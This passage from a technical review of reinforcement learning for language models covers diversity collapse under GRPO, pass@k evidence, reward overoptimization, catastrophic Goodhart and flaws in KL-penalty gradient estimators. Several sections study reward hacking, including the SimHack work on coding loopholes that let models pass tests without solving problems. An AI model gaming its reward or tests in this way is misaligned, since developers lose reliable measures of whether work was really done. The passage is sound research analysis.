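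The remedy divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which cancels the multiplier. The policy settles where probabilities are proportional to rewards, so B and C would each receive half. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, GRPO settled on one, while the corrected version reached all of them and cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. The method estimates each probability from how often an outcome appears in a group of samples, so it needs outcomes that repeat, such as final answers. If every response in a group is different, all the rewards are divided by the same number and the correction has no effect.

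Random sampling adds to the drift. With eight samples per prompt, a response with a probability of 10% is absent from the group 43% of the time, and the update from such a group can reinforce only other responses. This would explain why some runs on the 1-or-2 task settled on the less likely number.

Many developers monitor this process through entropy, the average of $-\log p$, which is high when probability is spread out. For the same simple policy, entropy changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance between an option's log-probability and the push it receives. So entropy falls when training favours likely options over unlikely ones, and rises when it does the reverse. Cui and colleagues (2025) studied this mechanism in reasoning models. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the remedy from Cui and colleagues among methods that restrict updates on tokens with high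 covariance.

Entropy alone is a poor measure of collapse, because a model that learns to avoid wrong answers should lose some entropy. In the example, entropy starts at 0.90 and has dropped to 0.22 by the time 99% of answers are correct. The tilted optimum with the same accuracy has an entropy of 0.61, so only the difference of 0.39 represents lost variety.

### One attempt or 256

The largest body of evidence concerns pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a model's most common method fails on some problem and a rarely used one succeeds, so that $p$ is 1%. The model then has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If training makes the rare method ten times rarer, that chance drops to 23%, while pass@1 hardly changes.

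Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) raises pass@1 but often lowers pass@k for large $k$ below the starting model's. They argued that training does not extend what a model can solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. On 500 standard mathematics problems, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%. REINFORCE, a simpler method, lowered pass@256 on olympiad problems from 78.5% to 68.7%.

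With or without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises the objective solves each training problem at least as often as the starting model, so its pass@k cannot be lower for any $k$. The decline in pass@k must therefore come from the path of training, the limits of the network, or the way learning on some problems carries over to others. Part of it may also come from the trained models' outputs being less random at the same temperature, because Chen and colleagues sampled all the models at 0.6.

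Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to training on problems that the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 within about $10^{-15}$ of 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy. In their runs, the share of problems solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

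They also dispute Yue and colleagues' conclusion. Some problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but more went from solved to unsolved. Luck could account for part of this, since a model with a 0.1% success rate will fairly often solve a problem in one batch of 256 attempts and fail it in the next. Their intervention is stronger evidence. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes could lower it.

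Their full method gives most weight to unsolved problems. It was the only method they tested whose pass@256 matched or exceeded the starting model's on all four benchmarks, although the rise from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, amounts to three problems. It was also less accurate on single attempts, with a pass@1 of 37.1% on the olympiad problems against 39.6% for GRPO, so a developer who wants one reliable answer might reasonably accept some collapse.

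### Networks that cannot match the target

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives another reason why training can miss a varied optimum. When rewards are 0 or 1, a very small KL penalty makes one of the policies that are always right the optimum. This policy is the filtered model, which is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the odds among correct ones unchanged. But a real network may be unable to represent the filtered model, and training with such a small penalty then favours accuracy over variety.

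Suppose a model uses two solution methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. The filtered model would use them in a ratio of 9 to 8. If training can change how often the model chooses each method but not how well it executes them, the methods behave like single responses with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The gap is 0.1, as in the earlier table, so at $\beta = 0.001$ the best available policy essentially never uses the second method. As $\beta$ falls, the best policy the network can reach approaches one that uses only the first method, even though the ideal optimum approaches one that uses both.

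This case also helps settle a dispute about the direction of the KL divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and several other papers attribute the loss of variety to reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to minimizing this divergence, which is large when the policy gives responses that the target rarely gives. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, is large when the policy omits responses that the target gives often. In the standard textbook example, which fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, reverse KL places the curve on one peak and forward KL stretches it over both.

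GX-Chen and colleagues object that the bell curve fails only because it is too simple. A flexible policy can match both peaks, and the same policy then makes both divergences zero. Reversing the penalty that ties the policy to the reference model changes the target but does not help, because equally rewarded answers keep the same relative odds they had under the reference model.

Their objection holds for a policy that can match its target, but experiments suggest that large models often do not match theirs. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover toward the filtered model, using divergences ranging from forward to reverse KL. Settings near reverse KL gave the best pass@1, and settings near forward KL gave the best pass@256. The target was always the same, so all settings should have performed equally well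 if training had reached it. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li et al. (2026) also report that forward-type penalties improved both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and database queries.

The evidence from Li and colleagues is less direct. Their method raised solution quality on hard optimization puzzles from 40.1% to 43.9%, and they credit forward KL for the gain. But the method also introduced a new target that gives equally rewarded samples equal weight, as MARA does, and the loss they minimized was a squared error rather than forward KL itself.

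Changing the divergence may not be enough in long runs. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five standard recipes, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a Jensen-Shannon penalty, a symmetric relative of KL. In all five, accuracy dropped abruptly after a period of apparent success. They prove that if one solution strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to $\beta$, the optimum under either penalty puts almost all its probability on that strategy. The proof treats each strategy as a single option with a fixed reward, as in the two-method example.

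Huang and colleagues also propose a warning signal, which measures how similar the updates from different samples are. In a GRPO run, it crossed its alarm threshold early, well before accuracy fell. The signal requires samples from the run itself, so it can help monitor training but can't predict collapse from the objective alone. Their remedy prompts the model to try several named methods on each problem and adds a term that keeps any one method from dominating. With this remedy, training remained stable on AIME 2026, where all the standard recipes collapsed.

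## Reward overoptimization: rising scores and falling quality

Overoptimization occurs when training continues to raise the proxy reward while true quality stalls or falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, some reward models favour flattery, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

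The tilted optimum can produce this rise and fall on its own. Suppose the reference model can give three answers to a prompt: a weak one with probability 0.6, a good one with probability 0.399 and an overrated one with probability 0.001. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. Only the good answer is useful, so true quality is the probability of giving it.

| β | Average score | Good answers | Overrated answers | KL |
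|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 40% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 82% | 1.5% | 0.42 |
| 0.313 | 1.00 | 89% | 5.5% | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 1.26 | 72% | 27% | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 2% | 98% | 6.7 |

The average score rises with each row of the table, while the share of good answers peaks at 89% and then falls sharply. This reward model would have looked excellent before the policy was trained, because its scores have a correlation of 0.99 with true quality across the reference model's answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the reward mixes true quality with a spurious feature. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter term, reward hacking, for cases where the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. Only the last row of the table meets that definition.

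The turning point has an exact condition. Write $U$ for the score and $V$ for true quality. At the tilted optimum,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[V]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(U, V)$$

where the covariance is over the answers that the optimal policy gives at that $\beta$. Weakening the penalty improves quality as long as the better of those answers still tend to score higher, and quality peaks where the covariance reaches zero. In the table this happens when the average score has caught up with the good answer's score of 1.

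### Lucky errors and broken relations

A high score is partly luck. Let the score be true quality plus an error, $U = V + X$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the average quality of answers with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

This identity comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The developer gets half the improvement that the score suggests, but a higher score still means higher quality on average, so this kind of error can't make quality fall as scores rise.

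Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality breaks down. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. It learns to score longer answers higher, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, at lengths where writing more no longer helps. In their 2018 taxonomy, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call the selection of lucky errors regressional Goodhart and the breakdown outside the familiar range extremal Goodhart.

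### Two early theorems

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines proxies that omit something people value. One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers reward only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

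Suppose the system starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, which give a utility of 16, and shifts attention evenly from the last two attributes to the first two. Utility rises to 20 when all four equal 5, then drops to 14.1 when the first two are 7.07 and the last two are zero. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1.

Their main theorem shows that, under two conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount, whatever the algorithm. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. In the recommendation example the loss is limited because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. The theorem gives no estimate of when the harm begins, and optimization with a KL penalty may stop well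 before that point.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues asked when a proxy reward is safe to optimize. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering the expected true reward. For a robot that should clean three equally important rooms, a reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms.

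Almost no proxy reward is safe when a policy can give its answers with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A proxy that ranks every answer correctly can still be hackable. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 2 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. Switching from always giving the second answer to an even mixture of the first and third raises the average proxy reward from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the average true reward from 2 to 1.5.

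However, RLHF would not make that switch. When a proxy ranks all answers correctly, its covariance with the true reward is never negative, so weakening the penalty never lowers the true reward of the tilted optimum. A hackable proxy can therefore be harmless under this objective. Skalse and colleagues also warn that hackability does not guarantee hacking.

Researchers observed overoptimization before either theorem was published. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues published plots for Atari games in which the true reward collapsed while the learned reward kept rising. In September 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that optimizing against a reward model first improved summaries and then made them worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell presented their theorem that December, and the work on unhackable proxies followed in 2022. Practitioners already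 expected some trouble by 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues gave it as one reason for the KL penalty.

### The shape of the curve

Measuring overoptimization requires many judgments of true quality, and these are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labelled pairs, then optimized policies against each proxy and measured the gold score.

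They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n needs no training, and its KL divergence from the reference model has a formula. Let $v$ be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score below a given answer. Picking the best of $n$ multiplies the probability density at $v$ by $nv^{n-1}$, so

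$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n v^{n-1} \log\big(n v^{n-1}\big)\, dv = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This gives 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 for $n = 60{,}000$. The formula assumes that no two answers tie. It overestimates the KL for a model with few possible answers, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter upper bounds for that case. For example, if the highest-reward answer has a probability of 0.1, the KL can't exceed $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, however large $n$ is.

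Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves matched the gain in gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. The curves' coefficients, $a$ and $b$, differ between the methods and depend on the proxy.

| Method | Gain in gold score | $d$ at the peak | Gain at the peak | $d$ where the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $d(a - b\,d)$ | $a/(2b)$ | $a^2/(4b)$ | $a/b$ |
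| Reinforcement learning | $d(a - b\log d)$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. With $a$ three times $b$, best-of-n peaks at a KL of 2.25, or about 25 samples, and reinforcement learning peaks at a KL of about 55. If $b$ were 10% larger, the peaks would move to 1.9 and 32. The reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on the coefficients, so forecasting it requires much more accurate estimates of them.

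Gao and colleagues chose the curves by experimenting with the data, not by deriving them. The curve for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite. They did make one prediction in advance. They settled on the best-of-n curve using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the curve extrapolated well. As with other scaling laws, this prediction was based on an observed regularity. They interpret $a$ as reflecting lucky errors and $b$ as reflecting the breakdown at the extremes, but they did not calculate either from the objective.

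Other results from the same experiments bear on how developers control the problem:

- Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.
- Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.
- Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in gold score, so a safe KL for one method isn't a safe KL for the other.
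- A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given KL the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although this result may depend on the training settings.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different from the average. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer was a sponge out of 10 samples, a tornado out of 100, and a pothole out of 30,000. The tornado's gold score was much lower than the sponge's, but the pothole's was higher, so the gold model makes errors too. The experiments can't detect overoptimization that comes from a mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

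### The same pattern in DPO

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports a similar pattern for DPO and IPO. The researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts at seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak KL penalties, most runs performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO overoptimized less than DPO, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimization.

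The reinforcement-learning curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But the best-of-n curve, a quadratic in $d$, did about as well. Many hump-shaped formulas would fit such data, so a good fit is only weak evidence about the cause. A developer could not have spotted the peak from the usual training statistics, because neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implied reward was strongly related to the quality of the summaries.

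### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can have an enormous proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference model, yet no more true quality than that model. This result requires the error in the proxy reward to be heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. A small KL divergence is therefore not enough to show that a policy is safe, though developers often treat it as a sign of safety.

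We can construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of answers scoring above $t$ to $c/t$, while leaving the relative odds of the rest unchanged. These rare answers each score at least $t$, so together they contribute at least $c$ to the average score. Suppose that a fraction $t^{-3}$ of the reference model's answers score above $t$, and that $c = 10$.

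| Threshold $t$ | Original probability | New probability | KL with this heavy tail | KL with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 1% | 0.15 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 10 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the average score rises by at least 10 while the KL shrinks toward zero. In the second row, 99.999% of the answers are the reference model's ordinary ones, so a developer reading samples would notice nothing. True quality has not improved. With an exponential tail, in which a fraction $e^{-t}$ of answers score above $t$, the same gain always requires about 10 units of KL. The formula for the tilted optimum also fails with heavy tails, because its normalizing sum $Z$ is infinite at every $\beta$.

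The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome of a real run also depends on training dynamics, and that a bounded reward rules the problem out. Best-of-n offers some protection, since it can't multiply the probability of any answer by more than $n$. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimization remains useful when true quality has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless or harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to that of true quality.

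In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal questions became less accurate as its reward rose, even though its measured KL stayed very low. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL rose only from 0.001 to 0.007. By the end of training, the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. These changes affected the answers generally, so the cause was probably not catastrophic Goodhart, which would have left most of them unchanged. The KL may also be larger than it looks, because GRPO code usually logs an average per token, and 0.007 per token comes to about 2 over a 300-token answer.

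### When the tails are light

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger one, Starling, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, but found no sign of a heavy tail.

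With light tails and an error independent of quality, overoptimization should not occur at all. The reason is that $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ times $e^{X/\beta}$, so at a given $\beta$ the tilted optimum improves true quality exactly as much as it would with a perfect reward. The error uses up KL but does no other harm. If both are normal, the gain in quality is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}}\; d$$

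This is a straight line in $d$, like the first term in both measured curves, so it never turns down. The measured decline must therefore come from something the calculation leaves out. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is false, because features that produce a large error may also make an answer worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones do not.

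Weakening the assumption even slightly can undo the guarantee. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, true quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Answers with quality within 1 of the average have an error with standard deviation 2, and all other answers have no error. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased. Among answers that score at least $t$, average quality is about 0.56 at $t = 0$, 0.74 at $t = 1$ and 0.32 at $t = 4$. It falls at high thresholds because only mediocre answers can score above their true quality, and they come to outnumber the excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues give the limit for very large $t$ as 0. It is actually 1, because the mediocre answers with quality closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since average quality stays bounded, whereas with independent light-tailed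 errors it could grow without limit.

The overrated answer in the first table violates independence in the same way, since its error is large because the answer is bad. Whether there are many such errors depends on the reward model and can't be determined from the objective's formula. *MEND* (2026) used one training method with two reward models for images. Training on PickScore, a model of human preferences, raised both that score and the scores from other evaluators. Training on an aesthetic predictor raised its score from 5.2 to 9.7, but every other evaluator's score collapsed.

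### Forecasting the turning point

No theory can yet predict when overoptimization begins in a real language model without either being fitted to measured runs or knowing the true reward. The covariance condition comes closest. In principle, a developer could have people rate answers from the reference model, reweight those answers by $e^{U/\beta}$ and find the $\beta$ at which the covariance reaches zero. But the estimate is reliable only if the sample contains the overrated answers. A sample of 500 would miss the overrated answer in the first table about 60% of the time.

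Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive how the safe KL should grow with the amount of preference data. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. For $M$ comparisons, a KL budget of $K$ and a fraction $p$ of answers relevant to any one prompt, they prove that

$$\text{gain in true reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

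The first limit comes from how far a policy can shift a normal distribution within its KL budget. The second comes from the data, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, which limits how good the best of that many normal draws is likely to be. The budget should therefore grow like $\log(pM)$, so doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy, but $\log M$ fit almost as well. The test covered the height of the peak but not its location, which they found by trying many values of $n$ and keeping the best. The bound also levels off beyond the safe budget, so it doesn't explain why quality falls.

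*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studies coding tasks with loopholes that let a model pass without solving the problem. It predicts onset, defined as the first training step at which at least half the responses exploit a loophole. Its simulator tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other responses for each prompt, and learns from earlier real runs how each batch of responses changes them. Fitted to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the simulator predicted onset for eight new training recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate based on five real runs of the same recipe.

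This forecast is impressive and useful, since the simulator helped identify an order of training problems that delayed hacking by 97%. But the forecast needed runs in the same environment with the same loopholes, so it could not have predicted a new loophole. The starting rate of hacking was not enough to determine the onset, and a model that hacked more at first sometimes took longer to reach the halfway mark.

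The tilted optimum can also be used to predict whether training will make a particular fault more common. By the covariance formula, the share of answers with the fault rises when those answers score above the overall average. *CriticHack* (2026) applies this check to robots that learn from a visual reward model and may pick up the wrong object. The check takes 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. In nine studies, the rewards that failed the check led to more wrong-object attempts than the true reward did, and the rest did not. Seven of these predictions were made before training. By the tests for a good forecast, this is among the best results in the field, because it uses inputs measured in advance and predicts where the failure won't occur as well as where it will. However, the check doesn't predict when the failure will become serious,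 and it applies only to faults that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already commits.

### Penalties stronger than KL

The KL penalty can stay small even when a policy makes a very rare answer common. In the first table, the KL is 0.9 for a policy that always gives the good answer and 6.9 for one that always gives the overrated answer, although the overrated answer is 400 times rarer. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that the penalty should reflect how little can be learned about an answer from the data, which it measures with the coverage coefficient, the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own answers. The coefficient is 2.5 for the first policy and 1,000 for the second.

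The proposed remedy adds a chi-squared divergence, which equals the coverage coefficient minus one, up to a constant factor. Writing $z = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and adding half the chi-squared divergence to the KL, the optimum satisfies

$$z + \log z = \frac{r - c}{\beta}$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With KL alone the left side would be just $\log z$, so $z$ would grow exponentially with the reward. Now it grows roughly in proportion to the reward. For DPO, the change amounts to one line of code.

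In the three-answer example at $\beta = 0.1$, the new optimum gives the good answer 99% of the time and the overrated one 1%. With the KL penalty alone, those figures were 2% and 98%. Even at $\beta = 0.01$, the new optimum gives the good answer 90% of the time. The stronger penalty also blocks the construction behind catastrophic Goodhart when the reward has a finite variance, because the average score can then rise by at most the square root of the product of that variance and the chi-squared divergence. In the heavy-tailed example with $t = 1{,}000$, the chi-squared divergence is about 100,000, while the KL divergence is 0.15.

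*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, given enough data and a suitable penalty. A common fix that adds a supervised term to DPO has no such guarantee. But the stronger penalty works by heavily penalizing answers that are rare under the reference model, and some overrated answers are common. If the reference model apologizes in a fifth of its answers and the reward model overrates apologies, always apologizing has a coverage coefficient of only 5. Neither penalty would do much to discourage it, so the developer would have to fix the reward model.

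## When the computed objective differs from the written one

Training code estimates the KL penalty from a few sampled responses, rescales the rewards and clips large updates. Each of these steps can cause failures that analysis of the written objective would miss.

### Three estimates of the KL divergence

For a response $y$ sampled from the policy, let $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compares three ways to estimate the KL divergence from such samples, and tests them on two normal distributions. Noise here is the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate in that test, divided by the true KL.

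| Estimator | Formula | Error in the average | Noise at KL = 0.005 | Noise at KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $-\log \rho$ | none | 20 | 2 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12 (\log \rho)^2$ | 0.2% at KL = 0.005, 25% at KL = 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.73 |
| k3 | $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$ | none | 1.42 | 1.7 |

The k1 estimator comes from the definition of KL divergence, but it is noisy because it is often negative, while the true divergence never is. The k3 estimator adds $\rho - 1$ to k1. This term averages zero and cancels much of the noise. k3 looks like the best of the three estimators, and GRPO uses it in the loss.

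Schulman's comparison covers the value of each estimate, but training uses the gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that an estimate with the right average can have the wrong gradient. A change in the policy alters the KL divergence in two ways: it alters the log-ratio of each response, and it alters how often each response occurs. For k1 and k3, the exact gradient has a term for each:

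$$\nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla k(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[k(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, treats the sampled responses as fixed. If $k$ is part of the loss, the software therefore returns only the first term. For k1 that term is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y)\big] = \sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

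A k1 loss therefore applies no penalty on average, whatever the value of $\beta$, and only adds noise. For k3, the extra $\rho$ contributes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla \rho\big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, which is why GRPO's penalty behaves as Vojnovic and Yun calculated. Tang and Munos call the penalty incidental because it comes entirely from a term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term, $\rho - 1$, by 10 would leave the average estimate unchanged but make the penalty ten times as strong. The k2 estimator has exactly the right gradient, although its value is biased.

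With the opposite penalty, the best policy is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(c - r(y))$, where $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-response example, where the reference model writes the wrong program 60% of the time, the three losses lead to different error rates. (The figures leave out GRPO's other normalizations.)

| Estimator in the loss | Wrong programs at β = 0.5 | Wrong programs at β = 0.1 |
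|---|---|---|
| k2 (the written objective) | 17% | 0.007% |
| k3 | 24% | 5.8% |
| k1 | 0% | 0% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the k3 loss leaves one program in 17 wrong, while the written objective would leave about one in 15,000 wrong. The k1 loss does best here only because the reward is perfect and needs no penalty. Real GRPO code also applies k3 to each token, given the preceding text that the current policy wrote. Tang and Munos show that the resulting update is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses, so the k3 row is only a rough guide to what happens with long answers.

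### What happened in training

When the policy and reference model are close, the two directions of KL are nearly equal, so the choice between k2 and k3 should hardly matter. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with $\beta = 0.001$, and the k3 loss and a correct gradient gave similar rewards at a given KL. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the two starting far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, but the k3 loss made little progress.

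Six months later, *A Comedy of Estimators* compared k1 and k3 both as a term in the loss and as a penalty subtracted from each response's reward. In the reward, the estimate acts as a constant, so the gradient contains only the second of the two terms above. For k1, that term is the entire correct gradient.

| Setting | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | correct | stable |
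| k1 in the loss | zero | often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | opposite direction | stable |

The k1 loss was a fair test of the derivation because Tang and Munos had already published a prediction that training with it would be like training with no penalty. This held in the stable runs, but Llama-3.1-8B became unstable at three of the four penalty strengths, probably because of noise, which a calculation of the average gradient leaves out.

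The collapse with k3 in the reward also has a simple cause. The k3 penalty is positive both for responses that have become more common than under the reference model and for those that have become rarer. Penalising a response that has become rarer makes it rarer still, and its penalty grows without limit. This could have been derived before training. The average gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, and a policy can push this difference toward minus infinity by eliminating any response that the reference model gives.

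k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss, the other stable setting. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen2.5-7B's relative gains with k1 were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, and Llama's were 16% and 4%. But both settings did better with a smaller $\beta$, so k3 may have scored lower partly because it acts as a stronger penalty at the same $\beta$.

Results from other tests are mixed. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models that fill in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. With k1 in the loss, the policy drifted without restraint. With k3, the gradient had large spikes, as one might expect from a ratio that can become very large, and the paper recommends k2. But Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ARMOR* that a correct gradient did not fix a failing run. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B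 at its best point on a competition test, just before its scores began to fall, and continued training with a penalty for moving away from that point. With both k2 and k3, the penalty only delayed the decline at values of $\beta$ up to 0.1, and the model stopped improving at 1.0.

The k2 result also requires samples from the current policy. Most code makes several updates on one batch, so by the second update the samples come from a slightly older policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that k2 then becomes biased too, though generally less than k1 or k3. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that correct for older samples and shows that GRPO's KL term uses the wrong ones. The paper's full method scored up to 6 points higher than DAPO, a strong GRPO variant, but it also changed the clipping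 and updated the reference model during training, so the gain can't be credited to the KL term alone. The paper also treats k3 as a legitimate penalty, an extension of KL to weights that need not sum to one, whereas Tang and Munos consider its use a bug.

### Why GRPO can lengthen wrong answers

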